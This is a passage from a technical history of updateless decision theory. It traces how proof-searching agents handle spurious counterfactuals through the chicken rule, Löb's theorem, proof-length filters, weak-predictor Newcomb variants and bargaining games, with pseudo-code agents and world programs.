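If both lists start with 0, the agent takes the $10. By a similar argument, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $5, so the agent records a spurious 0 for it. This does no harm, because the $10 is still better. *Embedded Agency* describes a person in the same position, who knows they will take the $10 and can imagine taking the $5 only if they had gone blind. The prediction is absurd, but the person still makes the right choice. The formal agent gets into trouble because it can also have absurd beliefs about the better action.

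Benson-Tilsen also proved that only one search strategy guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. It starts every action's list with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol that counts as higher than any number. Under any other strategy, another action's true payoff may be higher than the lowest first entry on any list. The agent then never takes the action with that lowest entry, however much it is worth. The successful strategy works like the chicken rule, a remedy that Nesov had already proposed.

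These results apply only to agents that reason purely by deduction and use a provability oracle, which no ordinary program can implement. The order in the theorem is the order in which the agent considers utilities, which is unrelated to the lengths of proofs, so the theorem leaves orthonormal's question open. Benson-Tilsen expected the problem to recur in agents that use probabilities. An agent that knows too much about its own beliefs may deduce that it won't take some action, and then has to condition on an event of probability zero.

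### Proof length as a filter

Perhaps the agent could recognise spurious conditionals and ignore them. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested calling "if P, then Q" silly if some proof of not-P, or of Q, is shorter than the shortest proof of the conditional. The suggestion is aimed at the five-and-ten problem, where the agent proves "taking the $10 yields 0" by proving that it won't take the $10.

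Slepnev replied that people on the mailing list had already proposed this, and that tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat it. A malicious designer could use such tampering to set up new Löbian traps. Proving that an agent using the filter behaved well would require reasoning about the exact order in which the system lists its proofs, and nobody knew how to do that formally.

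Nesov saw some merit in proof length, since the argument with the shorter proof often seems more natural. But in a comment on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Nesov noted that a small difference in length means little. If one proof has 1,000 symbols and the other has 1,010, the difference may only reflect how someone wrote the axioms.

A later version of the idea came out of a MIRI workshop, and Scott Garrabrant wrote it up as an informal conjecture. Roughly, if PA proves that P implies Q, and has either no proof or only a much longer proof that P implies not-Q, then Q is what would have happened if P had been true. In 2015 Sam Eisenstat answered it with *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which uses these two programs:

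```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if PA proves "agent() == 1 implies world() == 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

PA is consistent, so returning 1 ought to yield 10. Yet PA proves that it yields 0. The argument, carried out inside PA, goes like this:

1. Suppose `agent()` returns 1 and `world()` does not return 0. Then PA is consistent.
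2. Since `agent()` returned 1, its search succeeded, so PA proves "if `agent()` returns 1, `world()` returns 10".
3. PA can verify a successful search, so it also proves that `agent()` returns 1. It therefore proves that `world()` returns 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is therefore inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

So PA proves that returning 1 yields 0, and it has no proof that returning 1 yields anything else. The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Garrabrant's conjecture implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had returned 1, which is hard to believe.

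The silliness filter doesn't catch this conditional either. PA cannot refute "`agent()` returns 1", because if PA were inconsistent it would prove everything, the search would succeed, and the agent would return 1. A refutation would therefore prove that PA is consistent. Putting a length limit *n* on the agent's search doesn't help. PA can then refute the antecedent by following the whole search, but not with a proof much shorter than *n*, because such a proof would let the agent prove that returning 1 yields 10, and it would return 1. But the bad conditional has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

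Eisenstat located the fault in step 2, an inference from the agent's action back to the search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but it goes from effect to cause. Pearl's causal graphs block such backward reasoning, but nobody had a good equivalent for logical statements.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* changes the premises in an attempt to save the conjecture. It adds both "PA is consistent" and "`agent()` returns 1" as axioms, although together they are contradictory, and compares the lengths of the proofs that follow. A utility of 10 follows from these axioms in a few steps, while deriving 0 takes a longer proof that uses Gödel's theorem, so the shorter proof now gives the sensible answer. The method also explains why a mathematician can reason from the premise that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, which takes a long proof to contradict, but can't reason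 usefully from a premise that leads to a contradiction immediately. Eisenstat then found a counterexample to this version too.

### Why substitution doesn't have this problem

In the five-and-ten problem, subroutine substitution assigns a utility of 5 to taking the $5 and 10 to taking the $10, so the agent takes the $10. The program with 10 substituted for the agent doesn't contain the agent, so knowing what the agent does can't refute any claim about that program, and there is no statement about the agent's own proofs to which Löb's theorem could apply.

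Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that this made the proof search look overcomplicated. When the world depends only on the agent's action, one can find the right payoff for every action by reasoning about the payoffs other programs would get. The paper kept the proof search because the goal was to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

People have proposed similar fixes since. In *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, the agent numbers its decisions. For each possible action, it considers a copy of itself altered to take that action as soon as it reaches the decision in question. This substitutes an altered agent rather than a constant. A proposal discussed in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* leaves the agent's source code out of the axioms the agent uses in its proofs. One commenter observed that this works by restoring a barrier between the decision process and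 the rest of the world.

Adding a little randomness has the same problem. Dmytry, a commenter on Slepnev's post about the malicious searcher, suggested giving the agent a small chance of changing its mind, so that no one could prove which action it would take. Slepnev asked how this would work in Newcomb's problem, where the world contains two instances of the agent. If one random event controls both, whoever wrote the world program has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each instance has its own random event, the agent learns nothing about the prediction from a random change in its action, and must again work out by logic how the two are connected.

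An agent that can't use its own code in proofs is safe from proofs that it won't take a particular action. But in Nesov's `world2()` it can't prove that the prediction will match its choice, so it takes both boxes.

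## 2011 to 2012: the chicken rule and the provability oracle

A spurious proof misleads an agent when the agent proves that it won't take an action and then treats what follows from that as information about the action. In 2011 Nesov proposed a remedy. Before comparing its actions, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it will not take one of them. If there is, it takes that action at once. The proof's conclusion would then be false, and a sound formal system proves no falsehoods, so no such proof can exist. Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe, and it is now usually called the *chicken rule*.

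In December 2011 Slepnev built the rule into a complete agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent has a provability oracle for PA. With the names used so far, it works like this:

```
def agent():
    for a in actions:
        if PA proves "agent() != a":
            return a                       # the chicken rule
    for a in actions:
        look for a utility u such that
            PA proves "agent() == a implies world() == u"
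        if there is none, give up
    return the action with the highest utility found
```

The post allows any formal system in place of PA.

### Two lemmas about Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's example is the Newcomb program, in which returning 1 means taking only box B. The proof that the agent returns 1 consists of two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and that returning 2 yields 1,000. Both proofs use only the text of `world()`.

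**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA proved that returning 1 yields 42. `world()` can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove that `agent()` doesn't return 1. The agent would discover this in its first step and return 1, so PA would have proved a falsehood. This can't happen if PA is sound. The same argument applies to action 2.

The agent therefore never triggers the rule, so it finds the two correct figures and returns 1. The argument relies on few details of Newcomb's problem, so it also covers the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that taking the $10 yields 0 would lead to a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent would then take it. When a commenter pointed out that the program "return 1" also solves Newcomb's problem, Slepnev replied that his agent works for many world programs.

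Another commenter thought the proof undermined itself. It shows that `agent()` returns 1 and therefore doesn't return 2, but a proof that the agent doesn't return 2 makes it return 2. The commenter concluded that any system that can formalize the proof must be unsound. But the rule applies only to proofs in PA, and PA can't prove Lemma 2, because that would require it to prove its own consistency. Our proof belongs to a stronger system, such as ZFC, which can prove that PA is sound. The agent could use ZFC instead of PA, but then the proof that it behaves well would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

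### Unsound rather than inconsistent

Slepnev first wrote that if the agent ever played chicken, its formal system would be inconsistent. A commenter called Misha noticed the mistake, and Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound".

PA would be inconsistent only if it proved both that the agent doesn't return 1 and that it does. PA can prove what an ordinary halting program returns, but this agent's output may depend on the oracle's answer that some statement has no proof. PA can't prove that such an answer is correct. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that any statement is unprovable would also prove PA's consistency. Suppose the agent checks action 2 before action 1, and PA proves that it doesn't return 1. The agent then returns 1, as long as PA has no proof that it doesn't return 2. PA can't prove that this condition holds, so it may never prove that the agent returns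 1, in which case it remains consistent despite having proved something false.

For the action checked first, "inconsistent" was the right word after all, as a later comment on the post shows:

1. From the agent's code, PA can prove "if PA proves that `agent()` doesn't return 2, then `agent()` returns 2".
2. Suppose PA does prove that `agent()` doesn't return 2. Then PA also proves that it has proved this.
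3. So PA proves that `agent()` returns 2, which contradicts what it proved before.

So if PA is consistent, the rule can't fire for the first action. When there are only two actions, showing that it can't fire for the second requires a slightly stronger assumption, that PA remains consistent when "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom. With that axiom, the system can prove that the agent didn't stop at the first action, and so can follow the agent's run one step further. Both assumptions are weaker than soundness.

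### What the oracle buys

According to a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, algorithms with time limits came first, and the oracle was mainly meant to remove the arbitrary limit. The oracle agent needs no limit because it asks about proofs of any length. By Lemma 2, it can't get two different utilities for the same action, so the order in which it tries the possible utilities doesn't matter. For Benson-Tilsen's agents without the chicken rule, that order could decide whether they took the $5 or the $10.

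Slepnev cared more about a second benefit, a definition of the best action. If PA proves a utility for every action, the best action is the one with the highest proved utility, and the agent always takes it. This definition is relative to PA, and a stronger system might prove utilities that PA can't. But it gives "best" a meaning even for an agent that is part of a deterministic world and has its own complete code and the world's, because the agent's choice is just beyond what PA can prove.

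No ordinary program can follow a chicken rule that covers proofs of every length and still halt, unless PA is unsound. If the program halts, PA can prove what it returns by retracing the run, and so can also prove that it doesn't return anything else. A program following the unlimited rule would find that second proof and contradict it by returning something else.

One commenter doubted that even an oracle could help. A halting oracle reports whether a program halts, but it is usually defined only for programs that don't call the oracle, and both `agent()` and `world()` call it. Slepnev answered that the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches PA's proofs for a particular statement, never about itself, and that this program doesn't need an oracle. The statement may well be about `agent()`, so the formal system needs some axioms about the oracle, but very weak ones seem to suffice.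 For the Newcomb proof, it is enough that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

### The rule hidden in the 2010 search

In the comments on Slepnev's post, Nesov dated the explicit rule to "sometime in April" 2011 and gave its original wording as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It came out of mailing list discussions about when an agent without an oracle will find the proofs its designer has in mind. Nesov wasn't sure anyone had published a proof using it. In December, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result there. Slepnev confirmed this account.

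The August 2010 agent already behaved much as if it had the chicken rule. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev observed that if the agent derived a contradiction from one of its actions, it would expect arbitrarily high utility from that action and take it. The rule is a side effect of searching for the highest utility, but only if the agent collects all the theorems within its limit before it chooses. The oracle agent looks for only one utility per action, so it needs the explicit rule.

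A discussion in March 2013 considered whether an agent could drop the limit and keep the side effect. One participant imagined a more powerful oracle that would let the agent survey every theorem of the form "if I take action *a*, utility is at least *u*". The agent would take the action with the highest *u*, and return an error if there was no highest. Another participant showed that this agent always returns an error. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. Then PA proves that the agent doesn't take any of the actions, so for each action it proves that taking it yields at least *u*, for every number *u*. There is no highest *u*, so the agent returns an error. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent returns an error. The first participant agreed, and knew of no fix that didn't amount to playing chicken.

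Löb's theorem also shows why the rule is hard to do without. Suppose an agent's code guarantees the opposite, that the agent won't take the $10 if PA proves it won't. PA can prove this guarantee from the code, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves that the agent won't take the $10. The agent therefore never takes it, regardless of the world program and its payoffs.

### A finite rule for agents without an oracle

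In March 2012 Nesov set out a version that an ordinary program could, in principle, run. Nesov called the rule a *diagonal step*, after the standard proof that no program can decide whether every other program halts. If such a predictor existed, one could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. An agent can use the same trick against any reasoner it has the resources to simulate, including its own proof search.

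The finite version works because an agent needs to be ignorant of its decision only until it decides. In Newcomb's problem, the proofs of the two correct payoffs depend only on the text of `world()`, so a designer can work out a length *L* that is enough for both. If the agent tries proofs in order of length, it will decide by the time it has tried every proof up to *L*. It therefore checks every proof up to some threshold before it starts comparing payoffs, and contradicts any prediction of its action it finds.

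A threshold of *L* keeps the agent from proving what it will do before it does it. To rule out every wrong payoff as well, the threshold has to be higher. Suppose there were a proof within *L* that returning 1 yields 0. Combined with the proof of the correct payoff, it would give a proof, slightly longer than 2*L*, that the agent doesn't return 1. If the threshold were above that length, the agent would find this proof and return 1, which is impossible if PA is sound. So if *L* is 300 symbols, the threshold should be somewhat more than 600. Nesov's finite rule gives the same guarantee as the oracle, but somebody has to know *L*.

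A commenter objected that the threshold is part of the agent's code. Raising it changes the agent, which may lengthen the proofs about what the agent's actions lead to. *L* then rises, the threshold has to rise with it, and for some agents the threshold may never be high enough. The person who replied conceded that this was possible. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the relevant proofs don't involve the agent's code. In general, one needs a value of *L* that is still large enough after the threshold has been set from it, and there was no general method for finding one.

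### Letting the agent find the length itself

Later that month Slepnev removed the need to know *L* in advance. The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* measures the proofs that it happens to find:

1. Search for proofs that an action yields some utility until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let *L* be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10^*L* for one that the agent doesn't take some action. If there is one, take that action.
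3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest utility from step 1.

Slepnev tried it on the five-and-ten problem, where returning 1 takes the $5 and returning 2 takes the $10. Suppose that in step 1 the agent finds a spurious proof that returning 2 yields 0. The proof has to include the statement being proved, so *L* is probably larger than the length of the source code of `world()`. The correct proof, that returning 2 yields 10, then fits easily within 10^*L*. The two proofs together imply that the agent doesn't return 2, and the proof of this also fits easily within 10^*L*. The agent finds it in step 2 and returns 2, so PA has proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore never produces the spurious proof in step 1.

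One reader thought that step 2 only checked the proofs from step 1, and did nothing useful when it found a fault. Nesov replied that step 2 changes which proofs exist. Without step 2, there might be a short proof that returning 1 yields 100, but step 2 makes any such proof very long. Nesov wrote that the agent takes the first argument it finds and then will "actively defend it against any close competition". He saw this as combining the diagonal step with the idea of preferring shorter proofs.

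Another commenter asked why Slepnev used 10^*L* when *L* + 1 would do. If a spurious proof works by first refuting an action, it contains a refutation shorter than itself, and a search up to *L* will find it. Slepnev agreed that *L* + 1 should work in practice, but said the faster growth was for "psychological reassurance" and made it easier to prove things about the agent. Nesov defended the wide gap because, with *L* + 1, the agent might settle on one payoff when a proof of a different one was only ten symbols longer.

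The commenter also asked whether anyone knew of a spurious proof that did not begin by refuting the action, and nobody in that exchange offered one. Eisenstat's 2015 counterexample comes close, because its misleading conditional has a far shorter proof than any refutation of the action. His agent is built differently, but the example suggests that the wide gap is needed.

The design still fails if the correct proof is more than exponentially longer than a spurious one. Replacing 10^*L* with a faster-growing function only moves the point of failure. Slepnev expected that someone could build a malicious world that causes this failure, though he hadn't found one. If PA proves no utility for some action, step 1 may never end. The correctness proof also depends on how the world program is written, and may not hold for another program that returns the same value. Slepnev didn't mind this because,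 like Nesov, he thought that world programs with the same output can pose different decision problems.

### The same agent as a formula

Slepnev's proofs were brief sketches. In February 2012 Nisan wrote them out in full, with formulas of arithmetic in place of programs. A formula can contain the condition "PA proves that this agent defects" without anyone having to compute whether PA does, so Nisan needed no oracle. The formula refers to itself through the *diagonal lemma*, which also produces the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem.

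Nisan's agent has two actions, C (cooperate) and D (defect). If PA proves that it will do one of them, it does the other. Failing that, it cooperates if PA proves specific payoffs for C and D, with the one for C higher, and defects otherwise. Nisan assumed that PA stays consistent when "PA is consistent" is added to it, and proved three things:

- The agent never plays chicken.
- In a one-player problem where C pays *a* and D pays *b*, it chooses C exactly when *a* is greater than *b*.
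- Two copies cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and otherwise pays 2 to the defector and −1 to the cooperator.

Because defecting is the default, the definition treats C and D differently, and it might in principle succeed in the Prisoner's Dilemma only because of which action has which name. Nisan conjectured that the copies would also reach the better outcome if the effects of C and D were swapped, and later proved this in the comments. The original proof of cooperation used Löb's theorem. Slepnev had suggested that the theorem could be avoided, and Nisan replaced the proof with one that doesn't use it.

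Nisan's post originally described part of the construction as computable, but Nisan corrected this in response to a commenter's questions. If the agent were computable, PA could prove whether it cooperates, and the construction relies on PA being unable to prove this.

### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. Nesov had already partly answered this objection. Only flat predictions such as "I will cooperate" have to be unprovable. The agent can still prove conditionals such as "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", which it uses to choose.

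It is also unclear whether an agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule never fires in a sound system, but the agent can't prove this, because the proof would establish the consistency of its own formal system. As far as the agent can tell, the rule might make it take an action without regard to the payoff, which seems like a reason to delete it. Deleting it would expose the agent to spurious proofs again. Benson-Tilsen left the question unresolved.

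One commenter on the December post suggested a gentler method, in which the agent keeps its self-knowledge but sets it aside when it contradicts the action being considered. To consider returning 2, the agent first supposes that it returns 2. It then adds what it knows one item at a time, in a fixed order, and discards any item that contradicts those already accepted. Facts about the rest of the world come early, and the agent's code comes last. Slepnev hadn't seen the idea before. He thought the hard part was specifying "the world except for the agent", the same difficulty that had made substitution fail.

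In 2012 a critic hypothesized that a well-behaved agent doesn't need the chicken rule, which prevents an agent from proving what it will do before it has decided, and sketched an agent without it. For agents that reason purely by deduction and have a provability oracle, the argument from Löb's theorem counts against this hypothesis. So does Benson-Tilsen's theorem that only a strategy equivalent to playing chicken guarantees the best action. Benson-Tilsen regarded this as small evidence that an agent which knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to cripple its self-knowledge. These results don't rule out other kinds of agent without the rule, and later versions in provability logic drop the explicit rule.

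Evidence about the agent raises a different difficulty. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. A brain scan could then show that it is about to take the $5. If the agent added the scan to its axioms, it could prove that it won't take the $10, and the rule would make it take the $10, so one of its axioms would be false. The guarantee that the rule is never triggered holds only for axioms that are true whatever the agent does, so it doesn't cover a forecast of the agent's behaviour.

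The rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities either. They can't condition on taking an action that has probability zero, so the obvious counterpart of the rule is to take any such action at once. But Benson-Tilsen warned that in the framework for probabilistic logic that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013, this might raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but below every positive real number. Benson-Tilsen hoped that a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty would offer a better solution.

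### When the order of the checks matters

The oracle made the order in which an agent searches for utilities irrelevant, but in March 2013 a LessWrong user showed that the order of the chicken checks still matters. Two versions of Slepnev's agent, differing only in which check comes first, play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The D-first agent starts by checking for a proof that it won't defect, and the C-first agent starts by checking for a proof that it won't cooperate. Each agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but the two don't cooperate with each other.

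The argument adds the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, which gives a consistent system. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so the enlarged system proves that each agent's first check succeeds. It therefore proves that the D-first agent defects and gets 5, and that the C-first agent cooperates and gets 0. The enlarged system also proves everything that PA proves. So if PA proves that defecting gives the D-first agent a particular payoff, that payoff must be 5, because any other would make the enlarged system inconsistent. By the same reasoning, if PA proves a payoff for the C-first agent's cooperating, it must be 0.

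Suppose the D-first agent finds a payoff for each of its actions. Its figure for defecting is 5, the highest in the game, so it defects. That figure is true only if the C-first agent cooperates. But the C-first agent can expect only 0 from cooperating, the lowest payoff in the game, so it won't cooperate. The D-first agent therefore can't find a payoff for each action, and gives up.

In any world, not just this game, the only payoff that PA can prove for the action an agent checks first is the one the agent would receive if PA were inconsistent and the agent played chicken. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because `world()` returns the same payoff for an action whatever the agent's reason for taking it. It matters when another player would act differently if PA were inconsistent.

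One participant suggested that the agent could go through PA's theorems instead of its actions, and take the first action it saw refuted. The problem remains, because two agents might go through the theorems in different orders. They would be safe if PA could prove that both orders reach a refutation of the same action first.

Slepnev replied that he had claimed cooperation only for identical agents. He asked whether you should cooperate with a version of yourself that has an innocent-looking modification, even though you can't prove that it won't exploit you. He thought that UDT was essentially a theory for a single player that looks for its exact logical counterparts in the world, and that games between different agents probably needed a big new insight.

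## 2011 to 2012: weak predictors, unequal players and missing proofs

The chicken rule stops an agent from proving two different payoffs for the same action. It doesn't guarantee that the agent proves any payoff at all, or that a payoff it does prove is a good basis for choosing. In November 2010, before Nesov stated the rule, Slepnev had listed the open problems of the approach in a LessWrong comment. They included three that the rule didn't solve: a predictor weaker than the agent, a human who beats a superintelligence in a simple game, and a world whose payoff no program can compute.

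### A predictor weaker than the agent

In April 2010 Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem called "Agent simulates predictor", or ASP, which distilled some Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Dai and others had discussed. Slepnev posted it in May 2011, in *Example decision theory problem*, as a case where extra computing power leaves an agent worse off. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can reason about the agent in general terms. The agent can simulate the predictor. In code:

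```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a 2015 post, gives a worked proof. The predictor checks every ZFC proof up to a fixed length, and fills box B only if it finds a proof that the agent returns 1. The agent uses the weaker system PA but has no limit on proof length. It looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

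1. `predictor()` halts, so PA can prove what it returns by following its run. The agent has no length limit, so this proof is within its reach.
2. Suppose `predictor()` returns 1. Then PA proves that returning 2 yields 1,001,000, and the agent returns 2.
3. Suppose `predictor()` returns 2. Then PA proves that returning 2 yields 1,000 and returning 1 yields 0, and the agent again returns 2.
4. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, so it can carry out this argument in a short proof. The predictor finds that proof and leaves box B empty.

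The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

The same post shows that the agent wins if the two programs swap proof searches, so that the agent checks ZFC proofs up to a fixed length and the predictor searches PA proofs without limit. ZFC can prove that whatever PA proves about the agent is true. It can also prove that PA can prove what the agent returns, because the agent's search is finite. So the agent has a short proof that the predictor will be right. It concludes that returning 1 yields 1,000,000, finds no proof of a higher payoff, and returns 1.

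A commenter on the 2015 post noted that in the losing version the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so one could argue that taking both boxes is correct given what the agent can prove. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that returning 1 yields 0 but not that it yields 1,000,000.

An agent that uses subroutine substitution also takes both boxes here, unless somebody has marked the prediction as a call to the agent. With that marking, the agent takes only box B, and its calculation is short enough for even a weak predictor to follow. Proof search added a new way to lose, because the agent can work out the prediction directly, and the prediction then looks the same whatever the agent does.

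### Does the prediction depend on the choice?

Nesov had argued in November 2010 that there was nothing here to fix. On this view, the weak predictor is like a rock with "two boxes" written on it. Its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so the agent should take both boxes.

Drescher agreed that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision in UDT's sense, but questioned whether that was the right sense to use when choosing. Applying UDT couldn't settle this question. Nesov replied that the arguments for UDT's kind of dependence might still be strong enough to cover the case.

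Slepnev sided with Drescher, because a human could win the million and a UDT agent couldn't. Nesov saw this comparison as another instance of explicit dependence bias. It treats different agents, each paired with the prediction made about it, as options to choose from. An agent already in one of these situations can use only what follows from its own decision.

In 2023 a commenter rejected the comparison with a rock, arguing that the predictor predicts two boxes because it reasons that an agent with this much power will simulate it and then prefer both boxes whatever the prediction is. This seems the better description of Drescher's problem, since a rock would have the same thing written on it for every agent, while this predictor would fill box B for an agent it could see taking only that box. But the prediction then depends on how the agent reaches its decision as well as on what the decision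 is. A participant in the earlier discussions had made the same point, saying that reasoning that simulates the predictor is opaque to it, while high-level reasoning is transparent to it. So ASP falls outside the class of worlds for which Slepnev had claimed good results in 2010.

Others complained that the set-up was rigged. In Slepnev's formal version, the predictor has an axiom that the agent's system is consistent, but the agent has no such axiom about the predictor, which one commenter called an unfair advantage. If each had such an axiom about the other, both systems would be inconsistent, and if neither did, the predictor couldn't find its proof.

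### Deciding early

A reader of the May 2011 post asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than some limit would earn it only $1,000. Another commenter answered that the agent could prove this but had no way to respond to it. An agent that found the long proof but ignored it would succeed. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that would do this automatically, but his formalization didn't. The year before, he had noted that the existing versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking".

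Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, suggested a way to stop the agent from learning that the prediction is 1. The weak predictor tries to prove that the agent will return 1, and predicts 2 if it fails. The agent applies the diagonal step to the predictor as well as to itself. It searches up to M steps for a proof that the predictor will predict 1, and returns 2 if it finds one. But the predictor predicts 1 only after proving that the agent returns 1, so one of the two proofs would have a false conclusion. If both systems are sound, the agent therefore can't find such a proof within M steps.

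The agent may still be able to prove that *if* it returns 1, the prediction is 1, and this conditional is all it needs. If it proves this early, it can return 1 and stop, having computed so little that the weak predictor may be able to follow it.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't simply predict 2. Dai argued further that if the predictor does output 1, an agent that goes through all proofs up to a given length must find the one that simulates the predictor, and the diagonal step can't prevent this. Nesov answered that M is tiny compared with what the agent could compute, so the agent decides long before it reaches that proof. This answers Dai's objection only if the conditional has a short proof, and Nesov's list of open problems included proving that both players succeed.

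Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable. This is the old problem of finding where the world depends on the agent, now applied to opponents. Nesov had no complete algorithm but thought the agent might keep as many facts as possible unpredictable. Being able to predict an event only by assuming one's own action may be a good definition of controlling it.

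### A predictor with a time limit

Later in March 2012, Slepnev got exact results for a simpler predictor, with much of the credit going to Dai. The predictor simulates the agent for N steps, and if the agent hasn't finished by then, predicts that it will take both boxes.

The agent with a provability oracle wins whenever N is large enough. The oracle answers instantly, so the agent's running time has a provable bound.

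Without an oracle, an agent that searches for proofs exhaustively loses for most values of N. The predictor's code has to contain N, and a typical large number has no description much shorter than its own digits. Suppose N takes 100 binary digits to write. Any proof about the world program has to quote the program, so it is more than 100 digits long. The agent has to try all 2^100 strings of 100 digits first, which is more than N, so it is still searching when the predictor stops the simulation.

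N can also be enormous and have a short definition, such as a tower of exponentials. For these cases Slepnev modified the version of his agent that has no proof limits so that it also reasons about its own running time and can look for proofs of the form "if I return 1 within so many steps, the payoff is 1,000,000". Slepnev saw this as a natural extension of quining. He held that, with enough care, one can write a program that correctly judges its own running time, and so controls how long it runs as well as what it returns. One commenter asked whether the explicit reference to running time was necessary, but they didn't settle this.

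These problems come from the proof search. An agent that uses substitution with the right calls marked avoids them, because it only has to run two short programs.

### Replacing only the calls that provably match

gRR, the commenter who had tried to build a world that guarantees a spurious proof, also tried to combine the two methods. gRR's agent lists every call in `world()` that takes no input, and tries to prove that each one returns the same value as `agent()`. It then substitutes each possible action into the calls that match, and picks the best. gRR thought this would solve ASP, because the agent could know the weak predictor's output and still prove that it equalled its own.

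Slepnev pointed out that a scrambled world program might contain no recognisable calls. The idea also seemed equivalent to an earlier proposal of his, in which the agent looks for any function F for which it can prove that `world()` equals F(`agent()`), then takes the action with the highest F. With an unlucky search order, the agent might first find the function that gives 1,000 for every action. The two actions then look equally good, so it may take both boxes, and `world()` does return 1,000. The useless function is correct because the agent acted on it, as in the five-and-ten problem.

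Recognising a copy therefore still requires a proof that it matches the agent. Soares and Fallenstein count it as a bonus that the agent needs no separate method for locating itself, since the general search covers any proof that identifies its copies. But the agent needs a proof that works from the structure of the two programs. If both programs halt and return the same number, running them also proves this, but it reveals the agent's action, so the agent can't use that proof before deciding. For a well-scrambled copy, there may be no short structural proof.

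### Players who are not copies

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, taken from Slepnev, in which a human beats a superintelligence. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Identical programs handle this game easily because each can prove that the other will write the same number. Writing *k* therefore yields *k* if *k* is at most 5 and nothing if it is higher, so both write 5.

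In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev considered the case of identical programs with identical payoffs trivial. He called the case of different programs "moderately difficult", because the known solutions worked only by favouring one outcome in advance, as his July 2010 program favours cooperation. For unequal payoffs, he wrote that "we have no foothold at all".

The problem appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs if the second player gets 2.5 instead of 2 when both cooperate. Both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But each now searches for proofs about a different utility, so their programs differ, and neither can conclude from the text alone that their moves match. They then face the same obstacle that kept differently written August 2010 agents from cooperating, which is that PA has no short proof that the other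 player's search won't find a higher payoff for defecting.

Even with such a proof, the players would still need a way to choose which outcome to aim for. This problem is easy to miss in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome is better for both players than mutual defection. The number game has many possible divisions: if one player writes 7, the other can do no better than 3, and the same goes for 6 and 4 or 9 and 1. Identical programs settle on 5 because their choices can't differ. A method that worked for any two players would have to choose among these divisions, so it would also have to solve the bargaining problem of how two parties should split a gain they get only if they agree.

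A human playing against a UDT agent can exploit this. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very good predictor, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts the 9, proves that writing 1 yields 1 and writing more yields nothing, and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. Nesov gave the same answer as for ASP, that the problem statement had made the human a rock with 9 written on it. The 2023 commenter again disagreed, because the human writes 9 only after working out how the agent will respond.

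Slepnev's list also included a puzzle about mixed populations, known as 2TDT-1CDT. In the 2023 comment's version, a mutation turns one member of a group of timeless decision theory agents into a causal decision theorist. Everyone knows this has happened but not to whom. Two randomly chosen members then play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The timeless agents cooperate, since they are probably facing their own kind, and usually get 2. The mutant defects and gets 3, so it does better than the others and has reason to avoid becoming like them or handing its decisions to an agent like them. The commenter didn't think this refuted the theory but wondered how we could know that we aren't in the mutant's position.

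Substitution already had these difficulties. The human's number isn't a call to the agent, so it stays at 9 under every substitution. A player whose code is written differently also looks like a fixed part of the world. Proof search helps only where the agent can prove a connection.

Proof search also makes it harder to judge another program's options, as Slepnev had warned in 2010. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low in a world where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that returning Med would yield 3. The search may recommend Med, depending on the order in which it tries the options. Substituting each option in turn gives the right ranking immediately.

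### Actions with no provable payoff

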